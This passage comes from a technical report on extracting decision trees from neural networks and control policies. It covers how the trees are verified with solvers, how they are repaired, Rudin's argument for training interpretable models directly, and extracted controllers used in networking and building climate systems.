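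A surrogate and its teacher can also behave differently on new data. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise attacks and extracted a tree from it with a fidelity of 0.99. The tree's first split labels a record Heartbleed if the server's largest reply exceeds about 12,000 bytes. They then created 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with replies as large as before, but closed each connection after the leak, whereas the original attacker had left it open. The forest recognised none of them. The tree would probably have caught them all, because its first split depends only on reply size. It would have outperformed the forest by luck, so a surrogate still needs to be tested on new data.

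Kumar and Thing (2024) have since applied Trustee to other deep-learning intrusion detectors. Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding a shortcut is enough to discredit a model, but a model may still be unsound if no shortcut is found.

### How a tree and its environment become a formula

Testing covers only the inputs someone tries, but a solver can check every possible input at once if the surrogate is simple and the environment is known. The clearest example is VIPER's 31-node tree for toy Pong, which had a perfect score in test runs.

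The game's state is five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical speed, and the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle extends 4 units to each side of its centre, and the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step. The ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle without losing speed. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle.

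Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. A solver can't check an unlimited number of steps, so they proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen is back there within 40 steps. (At a speed of at least 1 unit per step, it needs at most 40 steps to fall 20 units and rise 20 units.) The same result applies again after each return, so it covers a game of any length.

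The next step is to write the game and the tree as linear conditions. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a set of inequalities and one action. For example, a leaf might say "move right" if the ball's horizontal position is above 14 and the paddle's is at most 10. Given the action, and given whether the ball hits a wall, the next state is a linear function of the current one: the new ball position is the old one plus the speed, and the paddle shifts by a fixed amount. Combining every leaf with every kind of bounce divides the states into k pieces $S_1, \dots, S_k$, each with its own linear rule $M_i$ (with constants folded in). One step of the game is then

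$$\phi_t = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\big(s_{t-1} \in S_i \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = M_i s_{t-1}\big),$$

where ∧ means "and". The paper prints "or" between the k statements, which must be a slip. Every state lies outside most of the pieces, so at least one of the "if" statements would always hold trivially, and the formula would allow any movement at all.

Write $Y_0$ for the states with the ball in the upper half. The claim to prove is

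$$\big(s_0 \in Y_0 \,\wedge\, \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_{40}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(s_1 \in Y_0 \,\vee\, \dots \,\vee\, s_{40} \in Y_0\big),$$

where ∨ means "or". One gives the solver the opposite of this claim: a start in the upper half and 40 steps that obey the rules, none of which ends in the upper half. Z3, a general-purpose solver for such conditions, looks for numbers that satisfy all of them. If there are none, the tree can't lose. If there are some, they describe a game that the tree loses.

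In principle there are $k^{40}$ paths through the 40 steps, but the solver can rule out most of them early because they contain contradictions. Small trees help because they keep $k$ small. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but it usually has far more pieces.

### The losing start and two repairs

Z3 found that the extracted controller can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The network didn't lose from this position, so the extraction introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the network loses from some other position.

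They studied the lost game by hand and found two repairs. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that gives a safer action in a region of states where the tree had chosen a clearly bad one. The other was to make the paddle one unit longer. They ran Z3 again after each repair, and it proved that the controller never loses. Every run took less than five seconds.

Lengthening the paddle changes the environment, so only someone who also designs the hardware can do it. The new test doesn't require control of the hardware, and it doesn't change the tree's behaviour outside that region.

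### Cart-pole: ten steps, then two hundred

For a cart-pole task in which the cart has to move right, Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree with a single test and proved that the pole stays up. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step episode and replaces the true equations of motion with linear ones, which are accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. It also assumes that the four numbers describing the starting state are all within 0.05 of zero.

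König and colleagues checked six cart-pole policies for much longer. Three were the VIPER trees, and three came from SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly on the reward. Their verifier starts with a box that contains all possible starting states. The tree's tests split this box, for example at a pole angle of 0.01, until each piece has a single action. For each piece, the verifier then calculates a new box guaranteed to contain every state the piece can lead to, and repeats the process for the next step. A "safe" result is therefore a proof, but the new boxes are slightly too large, so an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

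All six policies had returns of at least 490 out of 500 and passed the ten-step check, but none passed for the full 200 steps, and one could be verified for only 27. For two of the VIPER trees, the researchers confirmed the failure by finding actual episodes in which the trees failed.

The repair method VESPA automates the repair that Bastani and colleagues did by hand. It traces each failing box about ten steps back, to states where a different action might still help, and starts half of the new training episodes there. It then verifies the retrained tree and repeats the process.

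König and colleagues tested VESPA on SYMPOL's trees. On cart-pole, the average number of proven steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 when the same loop ran without the failing boxes. The average return fell from 496 to 423, probably because the training episodes stopped at step 200 while the return counts 500 steps. No tree was proven for all 200 steps, usually because the verifier ran out of memory.

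On the continuous version of Mountain Car, VESPA worked much better. In 53 of 60 runs, the final tree provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, and the average return rose from 84 to 92. Without the failing boxes, 46 runs succeeded. The repair needs training episodes in a simulator, but a tree extracted from a network can be repaired without using the teacher network again.

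### Stability and robustness

A controller can also get a perfect return and still lack a property that the reward does not cover. Bastani and colleagues wanted a cart-pole controller that is *stable*, meaning that it brings the system back to rest with the pole upright. Neither the extracted tree nor the network it came from was stable, although both had the highest possible return.

They therefore extracted another tree from a classical controller calculated from the equations of motion. This tree has a single test, with a linear formula in each leaf. To prove stability, they used a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. A solver found one in 3.9 seconds. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the motion and covers every starting state in which all four numbers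 are within 0.03 of zero.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* had no equations for the Atari version of Pong, so it couldn't prove that the tree wins. It instead measured the tree's *robustness*, which is how far the input can move before the action changes. This is easy to calculate for an axis-aligned tree. Suppose the state is (3, 7), and the nearest leaf with a different action requires the first number to be above 4 and the second to be at most 6.5. To reach that leaf, the first number has to rise by more than 1 and the second has to fall by at least 0.5, so the action stays the same as long as neither number changes by more than 1.

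Bastani and colleagues calculated this distance for the 769-node tree at five random states, which took just under 2.9 seconds each. They ran Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, on a neural network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's distances were precise to within 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for the network's.

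Bastani and colleagues trained this network separately on the same seven features as the tree, so it was not the tree's teacher. The timings are from 2018, and the gap is probably smaller today, since *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists newer tools such as α,β-CROWN. Tree size also matters. The 7,967-node tree that DAgger needed for the same score took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

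### Properties of a drone team

Farooq and Iqbal attempted a proof for much larger trees. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15. Increasing the depth to 20 gives about 4,200 internal nodes but raised fidelity only from 97.9% to 98.3%. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received had a far larger effect, raising fidelity from 78.2% with the 14 raw observations alone to 97.9%.

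They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event from a list of states and transition probabilities. They then checked 18 properties for a team of five drones, which took 52 minutes. Sixteen held, including all five safety properties. The collision probability, for instance, was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The other two failed because the probability of capturing all targets in time was 43.8%, below the required 50%, and the probability of dividing up roles was 68.8%, below the required 75%.

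"Verified" is a weaker claim here than in toy Pong because, although PRISM calculates exactly, part of the model it works on is estimated. To keep the model small, Farooq and Iqbal check two drones at a time and represent the others by statistics from 1,000 recorded episodes. They also let each leaf sometimes choose a random action, to imitate its errors. They say the resulting probabilities are not guaranteed upper limits.

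The probabilities are also not proven for the networks. If a tree and a network disagree in a share ε of steps, the chance that they disagree at least once in an episode of H steps is at most Hε. This bounds the network's collision probability at 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The comparison with the networks therefore relies on 10,000 simulated episodes.

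### An adder that is correct for every input

Programs can be easier to prove correct than controllers because there may be no environment to model. To prove MIPS's binary adder correct, Michaud and colleagues translated it into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and wrote down what the program should do.

The loop is the main difficulty, and the standard solution is an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Here the invariant is that the carry is 1 if both previous digits were 1, or if exactly one of them was 1 and the previous result digit was 0. Dafny checked that each pass preserves the invariant and that the final result matches ordinary addition.

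Michaud and colleagues write that the adder works for any binary numbers, but the proof covers only lists of exactly ten bits, and a carry out of the last digit is dropped. There are only $2^{20}$ pairs of such lists, about a million, so running the program on all of them would have settled the same question in seconds. But the argument about the carry doesn't depend on the length, so it should extend to lists too long to test exhaustively. The proof is also for the Dafny version of the program, which was translated from Python by hand.

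### What a proof covers

A proof about a surrogate applies only to that surrogate. The repaired tree is proven to always win toy Pong, but the original network might still lose from a position nobody has tried. This matters little if the tree replaces the network, but it is a serious problem for anyone who verifies the tree and then deploys the network.

A proof also holds only for the environment as the formula describes it. The toy Pong proof assumes a ball that never slows down and a tree that receives exact positions. If a camera and a program supply those positions, the proof doesn't cover their errors. König and colleagues list the same limits for their verifier, which needs the equations of motion and covers a fixed number of steps. So the earlier tests on fresh and shifted data are still needed, because they can reveal that the model of the environment is wrong.

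If a surrogate matches its teacher on every input, anything proved about one is true of the other. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, convert ReLU controllers into exactly equivalent oblique trees so that the tree can be verified instead of the network. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster on Mountain Car and twice as fast on cart-pole. They suggest using the tree only for the proof and leaving the network in control.

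## Extracting a model or training a transparent one directly

The report so far has assumed that a trained network already exists. Someone who has only a dataset or a control task can instead train a transparent model directly. Training a network first and extracting a tree or program from it is then worthwhile only if the result is better than one trained directly.

### Rudin's case against the detour

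Rudin thinks the extra step is usually unnecessary, and disputes the belief behind it, that a model people can read has to be less accurate than one they can't. Her claim covers structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something to a person, such as age, debt or number of previous arrests. On such data, Rudin writes, there is often no significant difference between complex models (deep networks, random forests, boosted trees) and much simpler ones, provided someone has prepared the data well. Boosted trees are sums of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

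Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. An algorithm called CORELS, trained on records from Broward County in Florida, produced this rule list:

- predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and 18 to 20 years old;
- otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences;
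- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the rule list and COMPAS had similar true and false positive rates. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of the questionnaires contain at least one error.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark, though. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand, not with a standard machine-learning algorithm. The example shows that a few rules can match a commercial questionnaire, but not that they can match a good network. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

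The credit-scoring company FICO ran a closer test in 2018, asking contestants to build a black box that predicts credit defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores. The team won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on this data.

The third example comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models and then correcting the data helped much more, because it exposed errors and false assumptions about where the data came from. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. An extracted tree can also expose such errors, as Craven's did with the codons that end a protein, but every round of corrections then requires retraining the network as well.

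Rudin admits that good transparent models take more work. The task is to find the model f that minimises

$$\text{share of training examples that } f \text{ gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{size}(f).$$

With λ = 0.01, a rule list may gain a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of the training examples. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general. CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute by proving that it could skip most of the possible lists. Someone also has to know the field well enough to build meaningful features.

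Rudin's claim is weaker for other kinds of data. Her example for photographs is a network with an added layer that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It is about as accurate as the network it came from, but it is still a neural network, not a tree or a short program.

Rudin also proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The same practice would improve papers on extraction, many of which compare the surrogate with its teacher but don't report the score of a tree trained directly on the data.

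### Why a simple model often exists

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, tried to explain why simple models do so well. They studied the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model in a class whose training error is within a small margin θ of the best one's. If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

The most basic version of the proof treats the simple models as a random sample of all models. If 1% of all models are good and the simple class contains 500 models, the chance that none of them is good is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Real simple models aren't a random sample, so a second theorem instead assumes that every complex model has a simple model close to it and that a small change to a model changes its error only slightly.

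The experiments compared five algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 public datasets. The size of the Rashomon set was estimated by sampling trees of depth 7. On the datasets with the largest Rashomon sets, all five algorithms performed within about 5% of one another, and their results held up on test data. "Large" here means roughly one tree in $10^{39}$, because the number of possible trees is enormous. The algorithms also sometimes performed similarly on datasets where the measured set was small, so similar performance does not show that the set is large.

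A margin of 5% is generous. The trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted were only 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than their networks, so by this standard the two were equally accurate. The practical advice is still good, because running several standard algorithms takes little compute, and if simple and complex ones score alike, a search for a readable model is likely to succeed.

Noise partly explains why simple models do well on some tasks. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, showed that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios, or larger shares of near-best models. Simple models should therefore do well at predicting whether a person will reoffend or repay a loan, since the outcome depends on many factors missing from the data. Letter recognition has little such noise, and on that task the rules and trees in the ECLAIRE experiments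 were at least 30 points less accurate than the network.

### What optimal solvers find

The Rashomon argument implies that a good simple model probably exists, but greedy learners can miss it. Rudin warns that C4.5 or CART may use 200 conditions where five would do. Optimal solvers should help because they search for the best tree of a given size.

On ordinary datasets, DL8.5, a solver that finds the tree with the fewest training errors, did worse than CART. *MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) compared many ways of growing a single tree of depth 5 on 64 datasets, with between 100 and 1,000 training examples. On the 30 two-class datasets from the TabArena benchmark, DL8.5's trees had an average AUC of 59.4% with 100 examples and 69.2% with 1,000, compared with 64.7% and 73.1% for CART's trees.

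The set-up probably put the solver at a disadvantage. Each feature was divided into only five ranges, and the solver had ten minutes per task. Minimising training errors also doesn't necessarily maximise AUC, and with few examples the tree that fits them best may be fitting noise. But Rudin too notes that a company's optimal trees in 2017 were often no better than those of CART, which dates from 1984.

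Solvers are more useful when features matter only in combination. Wang and Johansson also built parity tasks like XOR and added decoy features, each a noisy copy of the answer. A greedy learner splits on the decoys and uses up its depth limit on them. DL8.5 avoided this error, and its tree served as the reference for the other methods.

### The case for a teacher

A teacher network can help find a model that direct training misses. Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) passed unlabelled data through a large, accurate network and trained a small one on its scores. The small network was often more accurate than the same kind of network trained on the original labels. It could therefore represent the better function, but training on the original data had not found it. This fits the Rashomon argument that a good simple model exists.

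But in the follow-up, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), students with only one or two convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter across an image) were still clearly less accurate than deeper networks with the same number of weights.

A teacher network can also clean up noisy labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a wrong diagnosis in their records. A tree trained directly on these records will partly fit those mistakes in its lower nodes, which may each contain only 20 or 30 patients. A network that has learned the general pattern labels most of the 50 the way it labels similar patients, so a tree trained on its output learns from more consistent labels. But if the network is wrong about a whole group of patients, the tree is trained on the same errors.

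In control tasks, there may be no labels to train on. A network learns by trial and error more easily than a tree does, although methods such as DTPO can train a tree directly to maximize return. Sometimes only the network is available, because its owner can't share the training data or has deleted it. Then extraction is the only way to get a transparent model.

### The same tree with and without a teacher

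TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four of its original tasks, but the two methods grow different kinds of tree. A fair test of the teacher keeps the tree learner fixed and changes only the labels. Wang and Johansson did this with two learners, CART and GradTree, which adjusts a whole tree at once by gradient descent. The teacher was TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on synthetic tables. It reads a labelled table and predicts the labels of new rows. These are the average AUCs on the 30 two-class TabArena datasets:

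| Training examples | CART | CART with teacher | GradTree | GradTree with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.7% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| 200 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| 400 | 69.7% | 69.0% | 67.4% | 68.4% |
| 800 | 72.2% | 73.2% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 71.1% |

The teacher improved GradTree by 1 to 2.5 points at every size, but GradTree still never beat plain CART. The teacher made CART slightly worse with up to 400 examples and slightly better with 800 or more. On the second benchmark, it also changed CART's score on two-class tasks by at most about a point in either direction.

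The tree benefited little from a strong teacher, perhaps because of how the experiment used it. The researchers copied each training example, gave the copy a label drawn at random from the teacher's predicted probabilities, and added it to the data. This doubled the tree's training rows but added no new inputs, whereas new inputs helped TREPAN when data was scarce.

The labels may also have added little new information. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) found in *Pocket Foundation Models* that when teachers of this kind label a row from their own training table, they mostly repeat the label they were given, with over 99.9% confidence. To avoid this, they divide the data into five parts and have the teacher label each part using only the other four as training data. Wang and Johansson don't mention such a step.

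Tanna and colleagues used this remedy to train boosted trees on 153 datasets. XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, had an average AUC of 87.2% with the original labels and 88.2% when it also used the teacher's probabilities. The teacher averaged 90.8%, so its probabilities closed just over a quarter of the gap.

Most of the benefit came on datasets with at most 21 features. There the students beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, by 1.1 points on average, against 0.1 points on datasets with more features. On a dataset about web advertisements with 1,558 features, the teacher scored 97.2%, slightly less than CatBoost's 97.8%, and its student only 95.0%. (The paper's abstract calls the CatBoost baseline tuned, but its description of the experiments says that no baseline had any tuning per task.)

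These students are far from transparent. Each has 300 trees of depth 6, which can hold up to 18,900 tests. They copy the teacher for the sake of speed, taking 1.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor instead of 151 on a graphics card. The study is still useful here because it measures the network's lead. The teacher beats boosted trees by three points on average, which is an exception to the claim that complex models rarely win on tables. However, Rudin's claim allows for better features, and this benchmark used the tables as they were.

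Copying a teacher can also make a student worse. In a small test on five datasets, small neural students did 3.4 points better when Tanna and colleagues turned off the part of training that copies the teacher's probabilities. According to the paper's formula, the students then learn only from the true labels, and the teacher affects only how much each example counts.

Wang and Johansson's own method, MotherTree, suggests a third route. It is a transformer that reads a labelled table and writes a decision tree of depth 5. Training it took 86 hours on four large graphics processors, but once trained, it produces a tree in about 0.2 seconds. On the TabArena tasks in the table, its trees scored 66.8% with 100 examples, two points above CART, and 72.2% with 1,000, one point below. The tree can be used without the transformer, but there is no teacher network to compare it with.

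### Extracted controllers for real systems

Extraction has its strongest practical results in control, where networks are often slow or bulky as well as hard to read. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a system that extracts trees from two neural controllers in computer networking. Pensieve chooses the quality of each few-second segment of a streamed video, and AuTO schedules the flow of data between servers. Metis follows VIPER, including the weights for critical states, and then prunes the tree. Extraction took less than 40 seconds.

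Pensieve's tree, pruned to 200 leaves, scored less than 0.6% lower on viewing quality than the original network. AuTO's tree performed less than 2% worse than its network. Meng and colleagues compare these losses with the networks' gains over hand-written rules, which were 14% for Pensieve and up to 48% for AuTO.

The trees extracted from Pensieve and AuTO were much lighter than the original networks. Pensieve's network adds 9.36 seconds to the loading time of a web page on an average connection, and the tree adds 0.06 seconds. AuTO's network takes 62 milliseconds per decision, by which time many short transfers have finished. The tree decides about 27 times faster, so it could handle a third more transfers in one type of traffic. Although it copied the network imperfectly, it reduced average transfer times, the real objective, by 1.5% and 4.4% in the two types of traffic tested, because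 it could make decisions that the network would have made too late.

Reading and changing the tree also helped. Pensieve hardly ever chose two of the six video qualities. On a link where the second-highest quality was always the right choice, it picked that quality only 0.4% of the time and kept switching between the ones above and below. The extracted tree had the same fault. Meng and colleagues then added more examples of those two qualities to the tree's training data, and the new tree beat the network by about 1% on average.

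Meng and colleagues tested prototypes of their extracted trees on a laboratory network of 16 servers and with recorded internet traffic. They ran the AuTO tree on a programmable network card, where a decision took about 9 microseconds. They say that directly trained trees can hardly match the extracted ones, but they support this with hypotheses about training rather than a measured comparison.

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) replaced a controller for heating and cooling in buildings with a decision tree. The original controller uses a neural network to predict how the building's temperature will respond, and a random search to look for good settings. Because the search is random, the controller can choose the highest heating setting on one run and the lowest on another in the same weather. An and colleagues ran it repeatedly for each recorded situation, kept the most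 frequent choice, and trained a CART tree on the results.

The tests used a simulated five-zone building for one January in each of two cities. Compared with the building's default controller, the tree saved 149.6 kilowatt-hours in Pittsburgh and 71.8 in Tucson, while CLUE, a newer planner, saved 129.6 and 32.5. The paper reports that the tree saved 68.4% more than CLUE, which is the average of 15% in Pittsburgh and 121% in Tucson. For the two cities combined, the tree saved 37% more. The tree takes 0.19 milliseconds per decision, and the original planner takes 213.

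An and colleagues also checked whether every leaf sets the target above the current temperature when a room is too cold and below it when the room is too warm. In Tucson, 88 of 1,646 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, and the researchers replaced their settings with the middle of the comfort range. The check covers every possible input, but it proves only that the tree corrects the temperature in the right direction. The researchers used the learned model of the building to estimate the probability that a comfortable room stays comfortable, which was about 95% in both cities.

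The trees have 1,199 and 3,291 nodes, which is a lot to read. They may be larger than necessary, because performance stopped improving after 100 training records, and a tree grown from 100 records can have at most 199 nodes.

More recent studies have tried smaller trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared surrogates with 3 to 31 tests on 14 days of held-out data. Growing the tree in stages, instead of training it all at once, brought it closer to the teacher's reward when the tree had enough tests. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) extracted a tree of 199 nodes from a network that reconnects parts of a power grid. The tree chose the teacher's action in 78.3% of test states, and agreement was 99.9% when the comparison covered the top three actions. A random forest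 with about 190,000 nodes matched the teacher in only 63.3% of test states, so a larger surrogate doesn't guarantee higher fidelity.

An extracted model can also replace only part of its teacher. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), the teacher is a language model that supervises a system and chooses recovery actions, and a tree learns from its answers while the system runs. A rule takes over only after the teacher has confirmed it in more than one episode, and the teacher decides any case that no trusted rule covers. The expensive model stays in service, so nobody can verify the whole system, but the tree doesn't have to answer in cases it has never seen.

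### Which route to take

- If the inputs are meaningful columns in a table, train transparent models directly first. If they are pixels or raw text, neither route gives a readable model unless someone supplies a symbolic state.
- Train a network or boosted trees as a yardstick. If their lead over the best transparent model is within the noise, there is nothing to extract. If the lead is several points, extraction is worth trying, with many new and realistic inputs and the directly trained tree as the baseline.
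- If the system needs a proof, choose the smallest tree that performs well enough, whichever route produced it. If the network has to stay in service, only an exact conversion lets the proof carry over.
- For control tasks, a complete description of a small environment allows a solver to search for the best small tree. With only a simulator, train a network and extract from it, especially if rewards are rare. With nothing but recordings, the tree can't learn to recover from its own mistakes, unless the recordings happen to contain similar ones.
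- If the training data is gone, extract.
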